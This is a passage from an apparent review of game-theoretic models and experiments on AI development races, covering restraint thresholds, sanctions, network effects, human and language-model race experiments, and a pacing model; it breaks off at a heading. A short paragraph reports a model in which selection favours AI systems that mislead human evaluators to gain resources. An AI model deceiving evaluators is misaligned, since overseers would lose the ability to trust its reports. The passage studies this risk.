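The threshold also holds only if the labs start each generation level, but a lab that sprints once may keep some of its lead. Suppose this lasting lead is worth 1 per generation to the lab even after its rival retaliates. The lab then gets 5 per generation during the punishment instead of 4, and the threshold rises to 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. If the lead is worth 2 or more, the punished lab does at least as well as under mutual care, so restraint fails however patient the labs are.

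If both labs know which generation will be the last, neither holds back in any generation. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten. In the tenth, neither can be punished later, so both go fast. In the ninth, each knows that the other will go fast in the tenth whatever happens, so neither loses anything later by going fast. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, so both labs go fast from the start and get a total of 40 each instead of 60, before any discount for delay.

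Restraint can fail this way even if the labs don't know exactly when the race will end. If both can foresee a generation after which δ will stay below 0.375, for example because a decisive system will probably arrive soon, restraint fails at that point and, by backward induction, in every earlier generation. An uncertain end date helps sustain restraint only if the chance of another generation always stays high enough.

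The unravelling starts only if going fast is the better choice in the last generation. When the harm from the danger is 4 instead of 2, neither lab gains by going fast while the other is careful, even in the last generation, so two careful labs could stay careful throughout. The last-generation problem is therefore worst when the harm is too small to deter a selfish lab from going fast but large enough that both labs do worse by racing than by being careful.

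### How the danger builds up

Each careless generation also adds to the total risk of disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 3 percent in each one, the total risk is 26 percent after 10 generations and 46 percent after 20.

A disaster that ends the race also destroys everything a lab would have earned later, so a patient lab has more to lose. With δ at 0.72, the later payoffs from mutual care are worth about 15.4 to each lab, while going fast for one generation brings an extra 1.2. Going fast is therefore a net loss if it adds more than about an 8 percent chance of such a disaster, on top of the harm already counted in the payoffs, even if the rival never retaliates. With δ at 0.9, the later payoffs are worth 54, and the threshold falls to just over 2 percent.

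### A race with income along the way

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) combines the recurring cost of safety, retaliation and a final prize in one model, and much of the later work on repeated AI races starts from it. Two teams need to complete a number of development steps to win. In every round, each team chooses safe or unsafe development and sells whatever product it has so far.

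| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the main examples |
|---|---|---|
| W | Steps needed to finish | 100 (short race) or 1,000,000 (long race) |
| b | Market income that the teams share in each round | 4 |
| c | Cost of safe development in each round | 1 |
| s | Steps per round for an unsafe team (a safe team makes 1) | 1.5 |
| B | Prize for finishing first, which tied teams split | 10,000 |
| pᵣ | Chance that a winner that was always unsafe loses everything | Varies from 0 to 1 |

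The teams divide each round's market income in proportion to their speed. With these values, a team earns the following in each round, before accounting for the prize and the risk of disaster.

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Team unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A team earns more in each round by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe teams also earn more than two safe ones, because they share the same market without paying for safety. Only the risk of disaster can make both teams better off developing safely.

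Han and colleagues compare always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe teams. A conditionally safe team plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous choice. In an experiment on a version of this race, people also tended to answer a rival's unsafe choice with an unsafe choice of their own (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*).

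In the simulations, 100 teams meet in pairs. They tend to copy teams that earn more, rather than calculating an equilibrium, and occasionally try a strategy at random. One strategy is more likely to replace another than to be replaced by it if it earns more when half the teams use each. This is called risk dominance. The table shows how high the risk of disaster, pᵣ, must be for safety to be profitable or to spread, assuming that nobody detects unsafe work.

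| Condition | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones | Above 0.33 | Above 0.50 |
| Always safe spreads against always unsafe | Above 0.78 | Above 0.64 |
| Conditionally safe spreads against always unsafe | Above 0.78 | Above 0.25 |

**The short race.** When W is 100, the prize is so large that market income hardly matters. Two safe teams split the prize after 100 rounds, so each earns B/2W, or 50, per round. Two unsafe teams split it after about 67 rounds and keep it with probability 1 − pᵣ, so each earns (1 − pᵣ)sB/2W per round. Mutual safety therefore pays more if

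pᵣ > 1 − 1/s.

For safety to spread, it must also do well against unsafe teams. A safe team wins half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, and it finishes s times as fast. Adding these up, safety spreads only if 1 > 3s(1 − pᵣ), which gives

pᵣ > 1 − 1/(3s).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk of disaster lies between them, every team would earn more if all developed safely, but unsafe development takes over. For short races, this is the range where Han and colleagues see a case for regulation.

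Conditional safety doesn't help in the short race. A conditionally safe team plays safe in the first round and falls half a step behind an unsafe rival. It then matches the rival's speed but never catches up, so it loses the entire prize.

The failure of retaliation depends on the rule that the team ahead always wins. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most models assume a winner-takes-all race, although shared safety testing or profit-sharing could make real competition less extreme. Suppose instead that a team that is half a step behind still wins with probability y. In the short race, conditional safety then spreads if

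pᵣ > 1 − 1/[(3 − 4y)s].

If y is 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.52. If the half step makes no difference and y is 0.5, the threshold is 0.33, and conditional safety spreads whenever mutual safety has the higher payoff. Retaliation can therefore protect safety in a short race if a small lead is not decisive.

**The long race.** When W is a million, the prize is tiny compared with the market income earned during the race. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2(1 − pᵣ), so the safe teams earn more if pᵣ is above 2c/b, or 0.5. Conditional safety spreads if pᵣ is above c/b, or 0.25. It does well because a conditionally safe team earns as much as an always safe team when its rival is safe, and loses only one round's advantage when its rival is unsafe.

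A race of a million rounds has no direct counterpart in AI, where a developer might release a new generation every few months. But the model's outcome depends on the size of the prize relative to market income. In the short race, the prize is 25 times the total market income over 100 rounds. A race of ten generations could count as long if most of the money came from selling each generation's products.

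**Detection.** Han and colleagues also include a chance in each round that unsafe work is detected. Customers then avoid the unsafe product, and a safe rival gets the whole market for that round. Detection hardly matters in the short race, because a round's market income is at most 4 and the prize is worth up to 150 per round to an unsafe team. It matters a lot in the long race, where a 50 percent chance of detection in each round lets the always-safe strategy spread at any risk of disaster.

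**More teams.** With N teams in a short race, mutual safety still pays more if pᵣ is above 1 − 1/s. But the threshold for safety to spread becomes

pᵣ > 1 − 1/(N × H × s),

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With two teams this gives 0.78, and with five it gives 0.94. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then beats all the safe ones. As in the founding model, more competitors generally make the race more dangerous, but here the effect comes from the spread of carelessness instead of a shrinking lead.

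### When slowing the race lowers welfare

Han and colleagues measure welfare by the teams' average earnings. Rules that enforce safety can lower this average in both kinds of race.

Requiring safety lowers teams' expected earnings if pᵣ is below 0.33 in a short race or below 0.5 in a long one. In a short race with pᵣ at 0.1, for example, two unsafe teams expect about 69 each per round, while two safe teams earn 51 each. In a long race with pᵣ at 0.4, two unsafe teams expect 1.2 each per round, while two safe teams earn 1 each. When pᵣ is between 0.25 and 0.5 in a long race, conditional safety tends to spread without any regulation, even though teams would earn more on average if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should encourage risk-taking in this range, for instance by monitoring less.

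This advice rests on several assumptions that matter a great deal when the danger is a catastrophe.

The model's measure of welfare leaves out the public. Suppose that in a disaster in the long race, outsiders also lose H per round for each unsafe team. Each of two unsafe teams then adds 2(1 − pᵣ) − pᵣH to welfare, and mutual safety is better if pᵣ is above 1/(2 + H). If outsiders lose 2 per round, as much as the team itself, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Conditional safety then no longer spreads at any pᵣ where it would lower total welfare.

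The result for short races also depends on measuring earnings per round. Two unsafe teams finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so the same prize is worth 1.5 times as much per round. Measuring per round makes sense if the teams can start another equally valuable race immediately, but not if the prize is unique. With a pᵣ of 0.1, each unsafe team's expected total is about 4,620, compared with 5,100 for each safe team. If total earnings matter and market income is negligible, mutual safety is better at any risk above zero, but safety spreads only if pᵣ is above 0.67, so regulation is needed between 0 and 0.67.

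Finishing sooner may still have some value, because society would receive the benefits earlier. If each round of delay reduces the value of the prize by 0.1 percent, finishing 33 rounds sooner is worth about 3 percent of the prize. A risk of disaster above about 3 percent would outweigh this gain. That threshold is far below the 33 percent in the original model.

The risk of disaster in the model also doesn't grow with the length of the race. pᵣ depends on the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, so a team that is always unsafe runs the same total risk in 100 rounds as in a million. If each unsafe round instead had a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 28 percent in the short race and about 96 percent in a race ten times as long. With a fixed risk per round, the total risk in a very long race is low only if each unsafe round is almost harmless.

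Finally, in the main version, only the winner can suffer a disaster. A conditionally safe team that loses narrowly to an unsafe one keeps its income, even though it may have been unsafe in nearly every round. In a variation by Han and colleagues, the disaster also wipes out the loser's earnings. The threshold for conditional safety in the long race then rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so conditional safety no longer spreads where unsafe development would yield a higher payoff. The thresholds for the short race stay the same, because a loser there has little income to lose.

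### Sanctions, rewards and well-connected teams

Teams might also influence each other's speed directly. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) adds two kinds of team to the short race, both of which always act safely. A sanctioning team slows a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. A rewarding team helps a safe rival go faster. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

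Sanctions can work even if they hurt both sides equally. If a sanction cuts both teams' speed by 0.75 steps per round, the unsafe team drops from 1.5 to 0.75 and the sanctioning team from 1 to 0.25. The unsafe team still wins, but it takes about 132 rounds instead of 67, so it earns less per round. The threshold for safety to spread falls from 0.78 to about 0.67. If the sanction is strong enough to stop both teams, the threshold falls to 0.33, and the sanctioning strategy spreads wherever mutual safety yields a higher payoff than mutual unsafe development.

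The weaker sanction helps only because the model measures earnings per round. It would hardly deter an unsafe team that cared about the size of the prize but not when it arrived, since that team would still win. A sanction that stopped the team from finishing would work whether earnings were measured per round or in total.

Sanctions that slow the unsafe team a lot, with little loss to the team imposing them, are even more effective, but they can also make safety spread when the risk is below 0.33. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because it lowers average earnings in the model. The objections to using average earnings as a measure of welfare apply here too.

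If a rewarding team raises a safe rival's speed by g and lowers its own by k, its strategy spreads against always unsafe when

pᵣ > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s).

The reward helps only if g is larger than k. With g = 3 and k = 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.44. Rewarding teams can displace unsafe teams, but they then give way to always-safe teams, which accept rewards without giving any. Unsafe teams can eventually invade again.

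Rewards don't produce over-regulation in the simulations, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. They don't account for the danger of speed itself, because a safe team in their model can go faster without any extra risk. In Gan's model, step hazard builds up with each gain in capability, so a reward that made careful developers much faster could increase the danger.

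In these models, any team may race against any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, instead placed teams on networks, where each team competes with its neighbours and may copy their strategies. On a regular grid, where every team has the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed. On networks where a few hubs have many connections, unsafe development became rarer across much of the range where regulation had been necessary in the short race, though regulation was still necessary in a smaller range.

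Networks with hubs also helped in the long race, where risk-taking became more common when it raised average earnings. But developers sometimes kept taking risks when safety would have earned them more.

Hubs have so much influence because a team's earnings are added up over all its races. A well-connected team can therefore earn far more than others and be imitated more. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's earnings by its number of neighbours, the benefit of the uneven network nearly vanished. Teams in this model differ in their number of connections but not in capability, so the model doesn't show what would happen if a few well-funded developers could also build faster than the rest.

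Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some of the most connected teams permanently safe. In the short race, a small number of such teams greatly reduced unsafe development by the others when safety was better for all, and reduced it less when it wasn't. In the long race, a single permanently safe team at the largest hub (0.1 percent of the population) usually made every team safe, even where this lowered average earnings. Regulators might therefore achieve a lot by requiring a few influential developers to be safe. But this result comes from large populations in which teams imitate one another. If only a handful of developers are at the frontier and one of them is unsafe, the others may care more about losing to it than about copying the most connected team.

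### Selection among AI systems

Some models from 2026 apply the same logic to AI systems. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model lineages of AI systems, such as model families, that spread when their earnings pay for more copies. An aligned system spends a fraction of its resources on helping people, which leaves less for copies. If the fraction is 10 percent, an aligned lineage is about a third of the size of an otherwise identical rival after ten generations. People's general prosperity can't make up for this, because it helps every lineage equally. Alignment survives only if people direct enough support to the systems that help them. If this support fully replaces the resources those systems spend on helping, the whole lineage becomes aligned. Otherwise, alignment can survive as a kind of insurance if people are more likely to restore aligned systems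 after a failure that hits the whole lineage. With a 2 percent chance of such a failure per generation and 10 percent of resources spent on helping people, Lo and Zhao's formula gives an aligned share of at most 20 percent. The share falls to zero if people restore fewer than about 86 percent of aligned systems and more than 14 percent of the others, and it also falls as systems become able to restore themselves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, doesn't explicitly model the resources spent on alignment but also finds that a lineage whose growth compounds faster takes over. If misleading human evaluators brings a system more resources, selection favours deception alongside real capability, so Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment. In these models, a small disadvantage in each generation is enough to make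 a trait rare, even if the systems don't intend to compete.

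## Experiments with people and language models

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment in which people played a short version of Han and colleagues' repeated race.

### A race between two strangers

Participants recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research studies, were paired at random and each asked to run a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 0.2 probability of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Players could see each other's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

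The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. Losers kept their earnings and faced no risk of a setback.

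Players earned the same points per round as in the original model. The table lists these points, then a player's expected total for a whole race, including the prize and the risk of a setback.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One safe round | 1 | 0.6 |
| One unsafe round | 2.4 | 2 |
| Whole race, always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Whole race, always unsafe, 10% maximum | 109 | 61 |
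| Whole race, always unsafe, 60% maximum | 49 | 27 |
| Whole race, always unsafe, 90% maximum | 12 | 6.8 |

With a maximum of 10 percent there is no dilemma, because two unsafe players expect slightly more than two safe ones. With 60 or 90 percent, two safe players do far better than two unsafe ones, and always playing safe beats always playing unsafe against a rival who always plays safe. But against a rival who always plays unsafe, always playing unsafe is better, even at 90 percent.

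### Neither hypothesis held

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by each participant's choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis.

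From the second round on, the two groups behaved almost identically, with players choosing Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. They did so even though, at those rates, a winner would have faced a setback risk of about 34 percent in the first group and 51 percent in the second.

After seeing the early results, the researchers added the group with a 10 percent maximum. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This is significantly higher than in the other two groups in a simple comparison, which treats the two members of a pair as independent. But the members react to each other, and regressions that account for this show no significant difference. The groups also took part at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the group with the 10 percent maximum, 23 percent of the group with the 60 percent maximum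 and 43 percent of the group with the 90 percent maximum. The regressions control for nationality, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

### What did predict unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their hypotheses and then looked for other patterns. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment, and the main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Each coefficient shows how a factor changes the odds of an unsafe choice. For example, a coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds by 1.83, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

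| Factor | Coefficient | p-value | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 | 0.002 | 65% |
| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.048 | 43% |
| Player's first move was unsafe | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 | 55% |

The first two rows apply when the player's own last move was safe, and the second also requires the rival's to have been safe.

The rival's last move has the clearest effect, but this effect shrinks in another analysis that gives each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

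The researchers named their paper after the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for it is weaker. The coefficient for a one-step lead, −0.296, is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Its sign also depends on the player's own conduct. After a round in which the player was unsafe and the rival safe, the coefficient is −0.296 + 0.466, or 0.17, so players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, race position has no clear effect.

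As Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, these are associations, because every move depends on the whole history of the race. The experiment also had no group that developed the technology without a rival, or for a smaller prize. It can show how people respond to a competitor's moves, but not how much of their risk-taking was due to competition.

### A model with four strategies

To interpret the results, the researchers ran the same kind of simulation as Han and colleagues, with the same three strategies and a fourth that starts unsafe and then copies its rival.

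Always playing safe is never stable in this model, because a player that is unsafe once and safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead of an always-safe rival and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player faces only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so it expects about 99 points, compared with 59 from a tie.

When copying strongly favours the better strategy, always unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10 percent, the strategy that starts unsafe dominates at 60 percent, and conditional safety dominates at 90 percent. Conditional safety succeeds at 90 percent partly because the loser of a race can expect more points than the winner. A conditionally safe player that meets an always-unsafe one stays half a step behind for the whole race and keeps about 17 points after nine rounds. The winner collects 118 points but has a 90 percent chance of losing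 them, so its expected score is about 12.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the model and found that, with strong copying, it predicts unsafe play in 99, 98 and 2 percent of choices at three increasing levels of maximum risk. People played unsafely in 64, 56 and 56 percent of choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han get a much better match by making players try a random strategy more often and respond only weakly to success. With these settings, a player comparing its strategy with one that earns 50 points more would switch only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by pure chance. The model then reproduces the general pattern, with more unsafe play in the 10 percent group and little difference between the others. But a population that chose among the four strategies at random would be unsafe half the time, which is close to what people did,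 so the good fit is weak evidence that people were using these strategies.

### Falling behind in theory and in the laboratory

The formal models differ on what a team does when it falls behind. In the founding model with public capabilities, the runner-up takes less care than the leader. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a team that is behind gambles only if enmity is high and the gamble might work.

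In the experiment, losing the race was nearly as bad as having a setback. An always-safe player that loses to an always-unsafe one keeps 5.4 points, while the winner gets about 122 if it avoids a setback. This is an enmity of 0.96 on the founding model's scale. A laggard that copies its rival from the second round on keeps about 17 points, which gives an enmity of 0.86. In the illustration by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard gambles at both values.

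However, this agreement is less informative because the experiment's rules let a trailing player take risks without penalty. A player certain to lose earned 1.4 points more in every unsafe round and never faced a setback. For a player certain to win, with a maximum risk of 60 percent and nine rounds, each extra unsafe round raised the chance of a setback by 6.7 percentage points, an average loss of about 7 points for a gain of 1.4. A player trying to earn the most money would therefore take more risks when far behind and fewer when far ahead, even without any fear of losing. The small size of the effect needs explaining.

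Older experiments on patent races suggest the opposite. Their players choose how much to spend on research, so a follower saves money by trying less. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players made the most effort when they were tied, and followers made the least. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races without a fixed end and also found that investment was highest when rivals were close. In most of its treatments, one leader tended to become entrenched. Both results fit Harris and Vickers's patent-race model.

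Whether a trailing competitor speeds up may depend on what speed costs. In the AI race experiment, speed came with extra income. A real developer trying to catch up might save money on safety tests but would probably have to spend far more on computing power.

The experiment also can't settle whether close races are more dangerous, which is the founding model's main prediction about public information. The regressions assume that each extra step of lead has the same effect on risk-taking, so they could show that laggards take more risk than leaders, but not that both take more risk when they are nearly level.

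### Small stakes and private risk

A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who caused it, unlike the disaster in most race models, and Fernández Domingos and Han list this among the limits of their study. A shared disaster could make players more careful if their recklessness hurt someone else, or less careful if they expected their rival to cause the disaster anyway. It would also remove the safety of second place, which makes conditional safety so successful in the simulations at 90 percent.

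Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of at most £5. People might well risk a few pounds when a board would not risk its company, though a company's managers may also be taking risks with other people's money. Real developers also face regulators, worry about their reputations, and don't know exactly how far ahead or behind they are.

The experiment gives some support to the repeated-race models' assumption that people respond to what their rival has just done. This habit makes retaliation a credible threat, but it can also spread carelessness. If the regression coefficients reflect real responses, each unsafe move makes another more likely.

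### The same race with language models

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported an experiment in which language models played the same race. They used two OpenAI models, three Google Gemini models and two Anthropic Claude models, most of them small and cheap. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of maximum risk. They also fitted a separate statistical model to each group's choices to find which information best predicted the next move.

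| Player | Unsafe choices in first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Race position |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
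| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe at nearly the same average rate as people, but the rival's last move accounted for only 7 percent of the predictive weight for its choices, compared with 48 percent for people, and its choices were hard to predict from any factor. An average can also hide an abrupt switch. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its rival was a copy of itself and did the same, so the rival's last move also seemed to predict its choices, although the level of risk explains both players' choices.

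The Gemini models made fewer unsafe choices as the risk rose. Gemini 3 Flash's share of unsafe choices fell from 100 percent to 72 and then 54 percent, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 percent at every risk level. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by the moves made and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, whereas Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

A model's choices may not mean much if it can't follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested only one model on the rules, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that is not among the seven in the table.

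| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff of one round | 100% |
| Recall the rules | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a round | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

Qwen knew the rules but did not keep track of the race. The wording of the task also affected its choices. When the researchers described the game as a technology race, Qwen never chose Unsafe at any level of risk, but under other stories with identical rules it chose Unsafe up to a third of the time. Larger models may follow the game much better, but the paper doesn't report this test for the seven larger models that took part. Their choices may reflect strategy, confusion or a reaction to the word "unsafe".

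Instructions affected the models' play far more than measured attitudes to risk affected people's. Five of the seven models received a description of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from one extreme to the other raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, unsafe play had almost no correlation with the gamble they chose, which measured their attitude to risk.

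### Races with three to five models

Most formal models predict that races become more dangerous as more teams join, although the founding model has exceptions. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano the rates were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size.

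This is a poor test of the prediction because adding players also changed other parts of the game. The market income stays at 4 points per round however many players share it, so two safe players each earn 1 point per round after paying for safety, but five safe players each lose 0.2. The prompts also grew longer, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

In the larger races, with no executive described in the prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63 percent of the time and the last player 50 percent. Pham and colleagues suspect that the rules cause this reversal, because Unsafe moves are faster and so the players in front tend to be those that were already taking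 more risks.

The same problem affects the human data, where it could hide part of a real tendency to take risks when behind. An experimenter could avoid it by giving a randomly chosen player a head start. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* varied who started as leader and who as follower, but none of the AI race experiments did.

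## Pacing against a safety threshold that keeps rising

In the repeated races, careful teams carried the same burden in every round. A burden can also recur because the limit on safe development moves. In the 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Carlsmith compares two quantities that rise over time. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI system it has built, and its safety range is the most powerful one it could build safely. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range.

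Safety research widens the range of capabilities a developer can handle safely. Developers use risk evaluation, such as testing for dangerous abilities, to see how close the capability frontier is to the edge of that range. They also need what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, the ability to hold the frontier back until the range has grown. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some of the ground is covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety research is a lamp that melts the slime, and risk evaluation is a weak flashlight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same picture to argue that a race makes much safety research less useful, because there is little to gain from finding out that a system is dangerous if nobody can stop building it.

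Carlsmith notes that competing developers have different ranges and frontiers, and that each may take more risk for fear of the others, but doesn't calculate what they would do. Fudenberg and Koh calculate this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* for two firms that share one safety threshold.

### The rules of the game

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster is possible only while the frontier, meaning the capability of the more capable firm, is above the threshold. It can then strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate increases with the gap between the frontier and the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

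A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so safety hurts a firm only by slowing its profit growth. To stay at the threshold, a firm must move at speed g forever.

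Fudenberg and Koh's main example uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of r = 3. The unit of time is arbitrary, but if it is ten years, racing adds 20 percent a year to a firm's profit growth, a racing rival takes away 10 percent, and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year.

### Three levels of risk

Suppose two equally capable firms stand exactly at the threshold. If both pace (that is, move at speed g), their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and they face no danger. Measured in multiples of current profit, this is worth

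1/[r − g(α − β)],

which is 0.4 in the example, or four years of current profit on the ten-year scale.

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the danger also grows. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is worth under the actual, rising hazard. If the effective hazard is λ, joint racing is worth

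1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

Comparing the two expressions shows that joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down, which is 0.5 in the example. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example, because its rival's continued progress reduces its profit.

These two cutoffs divide the levels of risk into three ranges, and the table gives an example from each. The last payoff column is for a firm that starts 0.1 ahead, paces until a racing rival catches up, and then races too.

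| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival always races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.389 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.322 | Pacing only |

Lasting restraint is impossible below 0.5. A firm that races from the threshold gets at least 0.435 whatever its rival does, so it would never accept 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing forever is the only possible outcome, even when strategies can depend on the whole history of the race. In the example, this stronger result would need a discount rate of about 4.7 instead of 3.

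Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms prefer the pacing equilibrium, as in the earlier coordination game where the danger outweighed the prize. Which equilibrium they end up in depends on what each expects the other to do, and the model gives no way to predict this.

Above 1, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never will.

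A profit-seeking firm may accept a high risk of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, on the ten-year scale, racing from the threshold leads to a disaster with a probability of 33 percent within five years and 80 percent within ten. Racing is still an equilibrium because a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, which they discount heavily.

### Why the leader doesn't slow down alone

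The model's central puzzle is in the middle row of the table, where each firm prefers joint pacing. The leader is in a good position to start it because its own capability determines the danger, but it does better to race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

Suppose the leader is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead, which is a year of full-speed progress on the ten-year scale. If it races at once, its payoff is 0.3448. If it paces, its rival gains half a unit of capability per unit of time and draws level after 0.2 units, or two years. During those two years there is no danger, but the leader's profit doesn't grow, because its own half-speed progress adds to its profit at rate 1 and the rival's full-speed progress takes away the same amount.

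The flat profit from those two years is worth 0.150 after discounting. Then the firms are level, the rival goes on racing, and the leader's best reply is to race as well. That is worth 0.3448 from that point on, but only 0.549 times as much when seen from the start. The total is

0.150 + 0.549 × 0.3448 = 0.3396,

slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately. The leader has bought two safe years with its lead, and the race then happens anyway.

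If the rival would start pacing once it caught up, the last term would use 0.4 instead of 0.3448, and the total would be 0.370. The leader would then prefer to slow down. So the leader's best choice depends on whether the rival would pace after catching up, and the leader has to decide before it can find out.

### Large leads and late starts

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader lets it. This can fail if the lead is too large. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold prefers to race forever if its lead exceeds about 0.3, or three years of full-speed progress, because its rival would take so long to catch up that the benefits of joint pacing would come too late. In the founding model, a larger lead lets the leader take more care, but here it can remove the leader's reason to hold back,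 because waiting gives up the extra income from being ahead. If the effective hazard is above 1, a leader at the threshold waits no matter how large its lead is.

The firms may also start above the threshold. If they are level with each other and 0.3 above it, safety takes six years to catch up. Their existing systems are dangerous all that time, so there is a 44 percent chance of a disaster during the pause. The firms still prefer this to racing. If they are more than about 0.65 above the threshold, they race forever, because a pause from that height would take 13 years and end in disaster about 93 percent of the time. They would give up their growth and hardly be any safer. An agreement that would have held at the threshold can therefore become impossible a few years later, although the danger is much greater by then.

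This assumes that all the danger is state hazard, which continues during a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends once both firms stop, there is no safety progress, and a firm that stops can't restart. If the firms had the example's profits and could see each other stop, they would both stop when the hazard rate reached α, or 20 percent a year on the ten-year scale. Real AI systems probably create both state and step hazard, and a late pause can achieve more when step hazard makes up a larger share.

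### Faster safety progress

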